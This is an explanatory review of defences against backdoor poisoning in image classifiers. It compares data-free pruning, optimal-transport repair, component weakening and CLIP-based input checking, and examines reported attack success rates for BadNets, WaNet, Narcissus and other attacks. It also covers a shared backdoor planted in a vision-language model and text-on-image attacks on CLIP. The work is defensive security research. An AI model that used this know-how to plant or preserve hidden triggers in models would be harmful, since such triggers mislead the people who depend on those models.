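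Tajalli and colleagues' measurements also show that clean networks have channels with high bounds. On CIFAR-10, the largest bound in a ResNet-18 was 6.09 for a clean network and 6.59 for one trained with 5% BadNets poisoning. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the clean network had the higher value, 4.92 against 4.64 for the poisoned one. A network's largest bound therefore does not reliably show whether it has a backdoor. The pruning rule can still work in these networks, because it compares each channel with the others in its layer.

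A channel's bound doesn't measure how much the channel affects the network's final output. Tajalli and colleagues describe the bound as an estimate of the channel's influence on later layers, but the formula contains no weights from those layers. If the next layer multiplied the channel's output by zero, the channel would have no effect, but its bound would stay the same.

Pruning the high-scoring channels is a stronger test. If attack success collapses, the backdoor needed at least some of those channels, although the scores may miss the right channels in other attacks. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the scores used by existing defences, including this method, often agree poorly with trigger-activated change. In their CIFAR-10 tests, this method left average attack success at 29.3%.

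### Why a less visible trigger may leave clearer evidence

The inequality also suggests a trade-off for attackers, because the less a trigger changes an image, the more sensitive a channel must be to produce the same response. Tajalli and colleagues found that the BadNets trigger changed CIFAR-10 images by an average distance of 2.84, while the colour-reducing BPP trigger changed them by 0.53. For the same response, the minimum Lipschitz constant is therefore more than five times as high for BPP. In the networks trained with 5% poisoning, the largest bound was 9.42 for BPP and 6.59 for BadNets.

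Other attacks fit this pattern less well. WaNet changes images by about half as much as BadNets, but the largest bound in the network it backdoored was slightly lower, at 6.33. Across all the attacks they tested, Tajalli and colleagues found only a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between how much a trigger changed the image and how much evidence the attack left in the network's channels. A subtle trigger may therefore make a backdoor easier to find from the weights, but not reliably.

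Large weights are not a reliable sign of a backdoor either. Li, Jiang and Yi found that penalising large filters was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet backdoors, but not those planted by DFST or LIRA, which they suggest produce smaller backdoor filters. Their measure of filter size differs from the merged spectral norm, so this result doesn't show that Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning would fail against DFST or LIRA.

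### Results on two image datasets

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks with a 10% poisoning rate. The attacks included Trojan, which optimises a trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network. The table gives attack success rates (%) before and after pruning.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | Tiny ImageNet: before | Tiny ImageNet: after |
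|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.0 | 1.4 | 99.9 | 0.6 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.9 | 1.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 2.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Label-consistent | 100.0 | 2.8 | 84.7 | 0.4 |
| Blend | 99.6 | 1.9 | 99.7 | 0.7 |
| Input-aware | 97.9 | 9.9 | 98.3 | 8.7 |
| WaNet | 99.7 | 0.6 | 99.9 | 1.6 |
| SSBA | Not tested | Not tested | 99.8 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **98.7** | **2.8** | **97.5** | **1.9** |

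Average clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 62.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The largest loss was 3.0 percentage points, for SSBA on Tiny ImageNet. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove on both datasets, but even its success rate fell below 10%.

These results are impressive for a method that uses no data. On CIFAR-10, three defences that each had 500 clean images left average attack success at 36.1% (fine-tuning), 39.3% (Fine-Pruning) and 18.2% (Adversarial Neuron Pruning). The last average is high mainly because Adversarial Neuron Pruning left attack success at 86.2% against all-to-all BadNets. Its average across the other six attacks was 6.9%.

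The comparison with a fifth method, neural attention distillation, is less reliable. This method repairs a network by training it to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy. For three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, both the preprint and the conference version of the paper list the same clean accuracy and attack success for it as for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Two different methods would be very unlikely to match this closely, so at least some of these figures are probably copying errors. The printed averages for neural attention distillation also contain mistakes. On Tiny ImageNet, the paper lists an average attack success of 62.1%, but the individual results average 45.6%. The averages for Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning do match its individual results.

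The method took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. The other four took between 12.35 and 25.68 seconds on a graphics card, because they had to run images through the network.

### Does the poisoning rate matter?

Unlike the batch-normalisation test, weight-based scores can remain just as informative when few training images are poisoned. They depend on what the network learned, and a network can learn a strong backdoor from few poisoned images.

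Zheng and colleagues tested this at three poisoning rates, but the 1% and 10% labels in their results appear to be swapped. The row labelled 1% almost exactly matches their main results, which are for a 10% rate. They also write that the label-consistent attack was hardest to remove at 1%, but the table shows this in the row labelled 10%. With those two labels switched, attack success after pruning on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

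| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 2.8% | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Trojan | 3.3% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Label-consistent | 10.0% | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Blend | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Only the label-consistent attack became steadily harder to remove as the poisoning rate fell. Zheng and colleagues kept u at 3 throughout, so the defender did not need to know the poisoning rate. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.8 percentage points, for the label-consistent attack at a 5% poisoning rate.

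### Choosing the cut-off

Lowering u prunes more channels. In the CIFAR-10 tests, attack success usually fell close to zero well before clean accuracy began to drop, so a range of values was suitable. For Blend, any u between 3 and 5 worked well. The range was narrowest for the label-consistent attack, possibly because its backdoor channels had less extreme scores.

Setting u too low can make the backdoor appear to return. For some attacks, the success rate rose to 100% as u approached zero. Zheng and colleagues explain that the network had lost so many channels that its predictions no longer made sense. A network that assigns every image to the target class has a 100% attack success rate, even if the trigger no longer has any effect.

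The best value of u also varies between datasets and architectures. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 but u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, although both networks were ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, they found that a value of about 9 was best for VGG-16 but did not work for the other architectures they tested. With u = 9, the rule can prune at most 1.2% of a layer's channels, and it can't prune any from VGG-16's first two layers, which have only 64 channels each. The BadNets backdoor in that network must therefore have depended on a few very extreme channels in the wider layers.

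Zheng and colleagues recommend a value between 3 and 4 as a default. VGG and SENet networks tolerated a wider range than ResNets did, so a default may work even when it isn't the best choice. rkteddy asks users of the method's published code, *Channel Lipschitzness-based Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, to adapt the scoring for VGG and PreAct ResNet. PreAct ResNet applies batch normalisation before each convolution, so the two steps can't be merged in the usual way.

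A defender without any images cannot measure how u affects clean accuracy or attack success. Researchers can measure both, for example by using BackdoorBench's *defense.clp*, a benchmark version of the method, to test a range of values of u and record the results. To remain data-free, the defender has to fix u in advance, which is riskier on a dataset or architecture that nobody has tested.

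## What other pruning defences need no real data?

A defender without images can't fine-tune a network to recover the accuracy lost in pruning. Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning mostly avoids this loss by removing very few channels. Other data-free defences alter the network more, so they need another way to restore accuracy.

### Pruning with random noise, then repairing the damage

*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* introduces Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing. The defender generates 20 batches of random noise images, gives each a random label, and adjusts the network's weights to raise the loss on them. The defender then measures how far each neuron's weights moved, as Lin and colleagues did with clean images, and prunes the 5% of neurons that moved most.

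This pruning removes the backdoor but can ruin clean accuracy. The original network is accurate on clean data but still has the backdoor, so the defender combines the two networks. Averaging their weights directly brings much of the backdoor back, so the defender first rearranges the pruned network using optimal transport.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Suppose several quarries supply several building sites. Each quarry holds a fixed amount of stone, each site needs a fixed amount, and each route has its own cost per tonne. The best plan minimises the total cost:

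min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ is the amount that goes from quarry i to site j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per tonne.

In this defence, the quarries are the neurons in one layer of the pruned network, and the sites are the neuron positions in the same layer of the original network. Every quarry holds the same amount. Each site's need is proportional to its neuron's weight change, so the most suspicious positions receive the most. The cost is the squared distance between the two neurons' weights. The new weights at position j are then a weighted average of the pruned network's neurons:

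w̃ⱼ = (1/βⱼ) Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ wᵢ

where βⱼ is the total amount that position j receives. Finally, the defender averages these new weights equally with the original ones.

For example, suppose a layer has a useful neuron with weights (1, 0) and a backdoor neuron with weights (0, 1), and the backdoor neuron changed three times as much during unlearning. Pruning sets the backdoor neuron's weights to (0, 0). Each neuron in the pruned network holds half the mass, and the two original positions must receive a quarter and three quarters, in proportion to those changes. In the optimal plan, a quarter goes from the useful neuron to its own position. Its remaining quarter goes to the backdoor position, along with the pruned neuron's half. The new weights there are (⅓, 0), and averaging them with the original (0, 1) gives (⅙, ½), so the neuron responds half as strongly to the trigger.

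Plain averaging would also halve this response. But the transport step also mixes the weights leading out of each neuron in the same proportions, so only five sixths of the backdoor neuron's original outgoing connection remains. This extra weakening, repeated over several layers, may partly explain why transport works much better than plain averaging. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with attack success in brackets, both as percentages.

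| Attack | Pruning only | Pruning and plain averaging | Pruning and optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.0 (1.6) | 91.3 (81.1) | 90.1 (1.1) |
| Blend | 69.1 (4.7) | 92.1 (16.8) | 92.0 (1.6) |
| LF | 54.2 (0.8) | 91.0 (60.4) | 87.7 (9.7) |
| SSBA | 40.6 (0.0) | 89.8 (40.6) | 85.3 (9.5) |

LF is an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

### Do noise and poisoned data rank neurons alike?

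The method assumes that unlearning on noise changes the same neurons as unlearning on poisoned data. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* supports this with plots of the last convolutional layer in two networks, one backdoored with BadNets and the other with Blend. Neurons that changed more in one kind of unlearning tended to change more in the other, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Some neurons may change a lot during any kind of training, so the plots don't show that the highest-ranked neurons carry the backdoor.

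The pruning evidence is stronger for BadNets, where removing the top 5% of neurons nearly eliminated the backdoor while accuracy stayed at 85.0%. For SSBA, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 40.6%, so attack success may have collapsed partly because the whole network was badly damaged. A separate test replaced the weight changes in the transport step with equal or random amounts. Only the real weight changes gave consistently good results, which suggests that the ranking contains useful information about the backdoor.

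### Results on seven attacks

The researchers tested all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100, using PreAct ResNet-18 networks with a 10% poisoning rate. Attack success ranged from 87.4% to 100% before the defence. The table shows attack success after the defence (%) and, in brackets, the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
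|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.1 (1.2) | 0.0 (2.1) | 0.0 (0.4) |
| Blend | 1.6 (1.5) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Input-aware | 0.4 (4.2) | 0.0 (6.1) | 4.2 (5.6) |
| LF | 9.7 (5.5) | Not tested | Not tested |
| SSBA | 9.5 (7.6) | 3.9 (1.1) | 1.3 (2.2) |
| Trojan | 7.5 (2.8) | 0.1 (2.0) | Not tested |
| WaNet | 10.9 (3.1) | 0.0 (1.1) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| **Average** | **5.8 (3.7)** | **0.8 (2.5)** | **3.4 (2.3)** |

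The paper counts a defence as successful if attack success ends below 20% and accuracy falls by less than ten points. All 16 tests meet this fairly loose standard. The method also worked against BadNets when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% or 1% of the data, leaving attack success at 2.0% or less. But with 1% poisoning on Tiny ImageNet, it reduced accuracy by 8.9 points.

The whole process took about three seconds on CIFAR-10. With 20 unlearning steps, pruning anywhere from 5% to 25% of the neurons worked against BadNets, the only attack tested across this range. Results on other architectures were more mixed. On a VGG-19 network, the LF attack still succeeded 18.4% of the time, and removing BadNets from an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 84.6%.

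### Weakening the strongest components of each layer

Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Clean and Compact*, remove the backdoor and shrink the network at the same time. Their method acts on components that spread across many neurons. Any weight matrix W is a sum of such components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, vᵢ, and adds a corresponding pattern, uᵢ, to the output. The singular value σᵢ sets the component's strength, and the largest singular value is the matrix's spectral norm. Phan and colleagues use Tucker-2 decomposition, a version for convolutional layers that separates the weights along their input and output channels.

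A trigger has to produce a strong signal to override the rest of the image, so Phan and colleagues suspected that it relied on the strongest components. As they weakened these components in a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor, the last convolutional layer's activations on triggered images shrank towards their normal level, while its activations on clean images changed little.

The defence has three steps:

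- **Weakening.** The defender standardises the singular values and scales down every component whose value is more than four standard deviations above the mean.
- **Compression.** The defender ranks the components of all layers by singular value and deletes the smallest ones until the network reaches the desired size.
- **Repair.** The defender generates 5,120 artificial images and uses them to train the compressed network to imitate the original. This training changes only the batch-normalisation layers.

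To generate the images, the defender adjusts their pixels until the compressed network assigns them chosen labels and their activations match its stored batch-normalisation statistics. Imitating the original network could bring the backdoor back. The defender therefore also makes adversarial versions of the images, x + δ, and minimises

‖F_original(x) − F_new(x)‖² − ‖F_original(x + δ) − F_new(x + δ)‖²

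The first term makes the two networks agree on the artificial images, and the second makes them disagree on the adversarial versions, which stand in for triggered images. Phan and colleagues found that the backdoored network assigned many of these versions to the target class, so the adversarial changes probably exploit the backdoor to some extent.

Weakening the large components accounts for most of the defence's effect on the backdoor. This step alone cut the attack success rate to 14.3% for BadNets and 3.0% for WaNet, compared with 4.5% and 1.8% for the full method. The repair step alone left the rates at 96.7% and 78.9%. Deleting small components mainly saves space, so an ordinary compression method that kept the largest components intact might preserve the backdoor.

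The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks, each in an all-to-one and an all-to-all version.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.17 million | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Half the size | 5.58 million | 92.3% | 2.8% |
| A third of the size | 3.72 million | 91.9% | 2.4% |
| A quarter of the size | 2.78 million | 91.2% | 2.1% |

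The smallest network also ran 1.83 times as fast as the original. On CIFAR-100, the defence reduced average attack success from 79.3% to 3.6% and accuracy from 70.1% to 67.1%.

The method did much worse in a later test. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, tried it against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, which still succeeded 55.3% of the time on average. WaNet's success rate was 94.1% before the defence and 94.0% after. They used PreAct ResNet-18 networks and, for most attacks, poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%. They were also testing a competing defence, so they had less reason to tune this one. But a defender without data couldn't tune it against the real attack either, so the low attack success rates in the original tests may not carry over to other networks.

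### Shuffled channels and generated images

In *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (2022), Cai, Zhang and colleagues detect backdoors by scrambling a network's connections. They suggest that the network encodes a trigger in only a few channels but spreads the features of clean images across many. The defender shuffles the input channels in up to four of the last convolutional layers, so that each filter receives the wrong channels, and measures how far each image's final features move. If the spread of these movements is unusual for one class, that class is probably the target.

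The method needs no clean images, but it needs the suspect training set, so it isn't strictly data-free. Across seven combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, it correctly classified 165 of 175 clean networks and 165 of 175 backdoored ones. Cai and colleagues chose the detection thresholds that gave the best accuracy on these same networks, so a defender would probably get somewhat worse results. The method also relies on most classes being normal. With five target classes out of ten, its AUROC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing, fell to 0.770, so it would probably detect all-to-all attacks poorly.

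Data-free distillation replaces the suspect network instead of pruning it. The defender generates images and trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the suspect network's outputs on them. However, *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) tested ten attacks and found that students could inherit the backdoor from the suspect network's outputs alone, even when the images contained no trigger.

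The paper's own defence filters out generated images that may carry backdoor information, then makes the student unlearn any backdoor it may still have acquired. *DHBE* (2023) uses a single training process that transfers knowledge from the suspect network and penalises any backdoor that comes with it.

### Checking each input with a separate model

Xu and colleagues object to detecting a backdoor by inspecting the suspect network, because the attacker has corrupted its parameters and can shape them so that the statistics used for detection look normal. This is a real risk, but corrupted parameters can still be good evidence, because the corruption is what the defence is meant to detect.

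Their results show that such defences are unreliable, but do not always support their explanation that attacks with input-specific triggers hide their traces in the network. In their tests, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning cut the success rates of three of these attacks, WaNet, BPP and input-aware, to 4.5% or less. The rates remained at 76.3% for Blend and 93.5% for SIG, which use one fixed pattern and are not designed to hide inside the network.

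The alternative, PRISM, leaves the suspect network unchanged and checks its predictions with a vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text. PRISM mainly uses a public version of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images. For each input, CLIP scores every class by comparing the image with a phrase such as "a photo of a bird". PRISM combines this score with the image's similarity to earlier inputs that it accepted as members of the class.

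If the suspect network predicts class ŷ, PRISM computes

Δ = exp(S_ŷ − max over i ≠ ŷ of Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the combined score for class i. Suppose the suspect network calls a triggered lorry a bird, but the score for "lorry" is 3 higher than the score for "bird". Δ is then about 0.05, which indicates strong disagreement. PRISM keeps a running record of Δ for each class and sets a threshold about two standard deviations below the mean, with a correction for skewed distributions. If Δ falls below the threshold, it uses the vision-language model's answer instead.

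On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced average attack success from 96.4% to 0.8% across eleven attacks, while clean accuracy rose from 92.0% to 93.2%. CLIP alone had an attack success rate of 0.4%, but its accuracy was 86.7%. The combination is more useful on traffic signs, where CLIP alone classified only 25.1% of images correctly. There, PRISM reduced average attack success from 79.0% to 3.6%, while accuracy fell from 98.0% to 93.4%. In tests of three attacks on 17 datasets, attack success never exceeded 6.7%.

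Pruning is a one-off repair, but PRISM runs a second model for every input. With CLIP, this took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The check also overruled some correct predictions on clean images (5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on Tiny ImageNet). The backdoor stays in the suspect network, so it would work again if someone used that network without the check.

PRISM also requires the defender to trust the vision-language model. When Xu and colleagues gave both models a backdoor with the same trigger and target class, the attack succeeded every time. An attacker can also mislead a clean vision-language model by writing text on the image. Adding the word "Plane" to pictures of other things raised attack success from 1.3% to 15.6%.

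A trustworthy general model may also have learned too little about a specialised task. On microscope images of tissue, using CLIP to check the suspect network reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 87.9%. A specialist medical model preserved more accuracy, but it contained the same backdoor, so 98.4% of attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues then used CLIP to check the specialist model and the specialist model to check the suspect network. This gave 95.8% accuracy and 4.5% attack success but required two additional models.

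## Which family removes more backdoors in side-by-side tests?

Each defence described so far did well in the paper that introduced it, but tests by other groups are a better guide to how the two families compare.

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct side-by-side test in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They tested twelve existing attacks against three data-dependent pruning defences (Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning) and one data-free defence, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning. They invented none of the four defences, but they have another interest in the outcome because their paper also introduces an attack designed to survive such defences, which looks more impressive when the older attacks fail.

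### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

The networks were ResNet-18s, and the poisoning attacks altered 5% of the training data. Each defence ran with its default settings. Fine-Pruning had 2,500 clean images, the other two data-dependent methods had 500 each, and Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning had none.

AdvDoor's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern optimised to push images towards the target class. SSDT gives each image its own trigger, works only on images from classes the attacker chose, and trains the network to hide the difference between normal and triggered inputs. The table gives attack success (%) before and after each defence. The means and medians are calculated from the individual results.

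| Type | Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets | 100.0 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 49.0 |
| Blended image | Blend | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 58.0 | 0.5 |
| Input-specific | WaNet | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Input-specific | Input-aware | 97.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
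| Input-specific | BPP | 99.9 | 18.9 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Adversarial pattern | AdvDoor | 100.0 | 98.7 | 28.8 | 44.6 | 6.1 |
| Clean-label | Label-consistent | 100.0 | 93.6 | 24.4 | 33.6 | 0.4 |
| Clean-label | Narcissus | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 94.6 | 97.8 |
| Feature-matching | Adaptive-Blend | 99.7 | 95.5 | 67.7 | 1.6 | 99.6 |
| Feature-matching | SSDT | 90.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Image style | DFST | 100.0 | 93.8 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
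| Direct weight edit | DFBA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| | **Mean** | **98.8** | **56.3** | **15.8** | **22.7** | **22.7** |
| | **Median** | **100.0** | **82.6** | **3.3** | **9.2** | **2.8** |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning has the lowest mean attack success rate, but the data-free method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, has the lowest median. It tends to work either very well or hardly at all. It cut the success rates of nine attacks to below 10%, but left BadNets at 49.0%, Narcissus at 97.8% and Adaptive-Blend at 99.6%.

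The ranking also depends on what counts as a successful defence. Xu and colleagues count an attack as defeated if its success rate ends below 60%. By that standard, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning each defeat eleven attacks, and the data-free method defeats ten. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* uses a stricter standard, which requires an attack success rate below 20% and an accuracy loss under ten points. By this standard, the data-free method defeats nine attacks, Adversarial Neuron Pruning eight, and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning seven.

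Clean accuracy shows that the data-free method failed in two ways. Against Narcissus and Adaptive-Blend, it lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so it removed few channels that either the backdoor or the ordinary task relied on. Against BadNets, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and half of the attacks still worked, so it removed some useful channels but missed part of the backdoor.

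Reconstructive Neuron Pruning stopped Adaptive-Blend but reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%. Clean accuracy also fell by 11.6 points against the label-consistent attack and 9.1 points against BadNets.

The input-specific attacks were the easiest to remove, even though most were designed to be hard to see. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small change to the image needs a strong internal response to have any effect, which fits the trade-off between how visible a trigger is and how sensitive the channels are. Narcissus was the hardest to remove, and no pruning method got it below 49%.

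For each of the other eleven attacks, at least one of the four methods left a success rate of 6.1% or less. But the best method varies by attack, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check which one worked.

Some of these failures come from how the defences choose neurons, because pruning different neurons could have removed the backdoors. Xu and colleagues also pruned networks using trigger-activated change, which requires the real trigger. For all ten attacks they tried this on, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. Those ten must include at least one of the three attacks that the data-free method failed to stop.

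### Fine-tuning as a yardstick

A defender with clean images can fine-tune the network instead of pruning it. Xu and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and four more elaborate versions of it against the same twelve attacks.

- **FT-SAM** trains the network to stay accurate when its weights change slightly. At each step it solves min over θ of max over ξ of L(θ + ξ), where θ is the network's weights, L is the clean loss and ξ is a small change that may be larger for larger weights. Adversarial Neuron Pruning runs a similar search, but it uses the result to learn a mask, while FT-SAM updates the weights directly.
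- **I-BAU** looks for one change that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, then trains the network to classify the changed images correctly.
- **FST** gives the final layer new random weights. It then fine-tunes the whole network with a penalty that discourages the final layer from returning to its old weights.
- **BTI-DBF(U)** trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger, then trains the network to ignore what the generator produces.

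The table compares all nine defences on CIFAR-10. Attack success and accuracy loss are averages over the twelve attacks. Zheng and colleagues measured the running times on a ResNet-18 with 500 images. They timed five methods, four of which are in this table.

| Defence | Clean images | Mean attack success (%) | Median attack success (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data-free pruning* | | | | | |
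| Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning | 0 | 22.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 s (processor) |
| *Data-dependent pruning* | | | | | |
| Fine-Pruning | 2,500 | 56.3 | 82.6 | 0.9 | 14.6 s (graphics card) |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 500 | 15.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 22.1 s (graphics card) |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 500 | 22.7 | 9.2 | 3.8 | Not timed |
| *Fine-tuning* | | | | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500 | 42.7 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 s (graphics card) |
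| FT-SAM | 500 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Not timed |
| I-BAU | 500 | 28.4 | 16.3 | 4.2 | Not timed |
| FST | 500 | 30.7 | 13.1 | 2.1 | Not timed |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 2,500 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 3.4 | Not timed |

FT-SAM beat every pruning method on both mean and median. Its worst results were 24.0% for Narcissus and 22.4% for Adaptive-Blend. A defender with 500 clean images and a similar network would have little reason to prune instead.

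In Xu and colleagues' tests, mean attack success is 29.0% across the five fine-tuning methods and 29.4% across the four pruning methods. For the families as a whole, these results don't support their claim that fine-tuning defences are generally more effective than pruning defences. Excluding FT-SAM raises the fine-tuning average to 35.0%, and excluding Fine-Pruning lowers the pruning average to 20.4%.

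Fine-Pruning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, even though it had five times as many clean images and includes its own fine-tuning step. Against DFST, it left attack success at 93.8%, compared with 2.1% for fine-tuning alone. Removing dormant neurons shouldn't protect a backdoor, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the two defences fine-tune.

The main reason to choose Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, the data-free method, is that it needs no clean images. On CIFAR-10 it matched Reconstructive Neuron Pruning's mean and lost about half as much accuracy. Speed is a weaker reason, since all the times in the table are under half a minute. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* measured 8.0 seconds for the data-free method on CIFAR-10, because it scores channels one at a time.

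### Results on other datasets

The data-free method did much worse on larger photographs. Xu and colleagues tested it on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs, and on ImageNet200, which has 200 classes of photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. The table gives mean attack success (%) over the eight attacks they tested on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Network | Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning | FT-SAM | I-BAU |
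|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 19.9 | 4.4 | 22.5 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 27.4 | 11.0 | 23.4 |
| ImageNet200 | InceptionNeXt | 69.4 | 32.9 | 32.8 |

The decline is clearest for WaNet, which after data-free pruning succeeded 2.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, 18.1% on GTSRB and 99.8% on ImageNet200. On ImageNet200, only BPP (2.3%) and Blend (23.4%) had attack success rates below 60% after pruning. Pruning the BadNets network on that dataset lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 percentage points and left attack success at 64.9%.

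The network and the training method changed along with the dataset, so these results don't show that large photographs are the cause. The cut-off may also have been wrong. Zheng and colleagues raised it from 3 to 5 standard deviations for Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes, but Xu and colleagues used the published default settings. They did shorten FT-SAM's training for ImageNet200, because the default reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%.

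The ImageNet200 tests did not include data-dependent pruning methods, so they compare data-free pruning only with fine-tuning. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* compares both pruning families on Tiny ImageNet. Average attack success was 20.3% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning, 52.9% after Fine-Pruning and 80.8% after Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning reduced it to zero but also cut clean accuracy from 56.3% to 28.4%.

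### Why one defence gets such different results

Results for Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning range from 1.4% to 77.5% on the same dataset, even against BadNets, the oldest and simplest of these attacks.

| Test | Network | Poisoning rate | Training | Attack success left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, main test | ResNet-18 | 10% | Learning rate 0.1, 150 epochs | 1.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, lower rate | ResNet-18 | 5% | Learning rate 0.1, 150 epochs | 6.4% |
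| Xu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 5% | Learning rate 0.01, 200 epochs | 49.0% |
| *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* | ResNet-18 | 10% | BackdoorBench defaults | 9.0% |
| *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* | PreAct ResNet-18 | 10% | BackdoorBench defaults | 77.5% |

The highest figure is probably due to the architecture, as the method's usual scoring step doesn't suit PreAct ResNet. The last two tests used the same benchmark, attack and poisoning rate, and both started with an attack success rate of about 95%.

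It can't explain the gap between 6.4% and 49.0%, because both networks were ResNet-18s trained at the same poisoning rate. The cut-off probably can't either, since the default for CIFAR-10 is 3 and Xu and colleagues kept the defaults. The clearest remaining difference is in training. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate a tenth as large as Zheng and colleagues did, and lowered it in steps rather than gradually.

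Training could matter this much because the method has no natural cut-off. Dunnett and colleagues point out in their survey that most filters respond to the trigger to some extent and don't form two distinct groups. If the scores of backdoor channels lie close to the chosen cut-off, slightly different weights could move several of them across it.

Chance may also play a part. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times with each of several defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most of them, but attack success varied a lot for more than half. They didn't test Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, but the variation they found is a reason to be cautious about results from a single BadNets network.

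The poisoning rate seems to matter more for some defences than for others. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied it from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10 with PreAct ResNet-18. With Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning, attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that heavier poisoning spreads the backdoor over more neurons, which makes it harder to prune without harming accuracy. But attack success also rose with the poisoning rate when they used no defence. Since the method works badly on this architecture, much of the rise may have come from the attacks themselves getting stronger.

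With fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, attack success first rose and then fell sharply as the poisoning rate increased. Wu and colleagues looked at the label-consistent attack to see why. At a 5% poisoning rate, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the neurons' activations. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the activations much more. A paper that tests only at 10% may make these defences look stronger than they would be against an attacker who chose a lower rate.

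Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU did relatively well at all five rates, except against a few attacks. Against SIG, Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%, so it can adjust how much it prunes to suit the network.

### What the larger benchmarks add

BackdoorBench is a shared code library and a set of results. Its 2024 version covers 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets and four architectures. Its team isn't fully independent of the defences, since it includes inventors of FT-SAM and one inventor of Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning.

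Wu and colleagues summarise each pairing with a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both falls are expressed as fractions, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. The score can make a weak defence look effective. In the test by Xu and colleagues, data-free pruning of BadNets reduced attack success from 100% to 49.0% and accuracy from 93.1% to 89.0%. That gives a score of (0.510 − 0.041 + 1)/2 = 0.73, even though the attack still succeeds about half the time.

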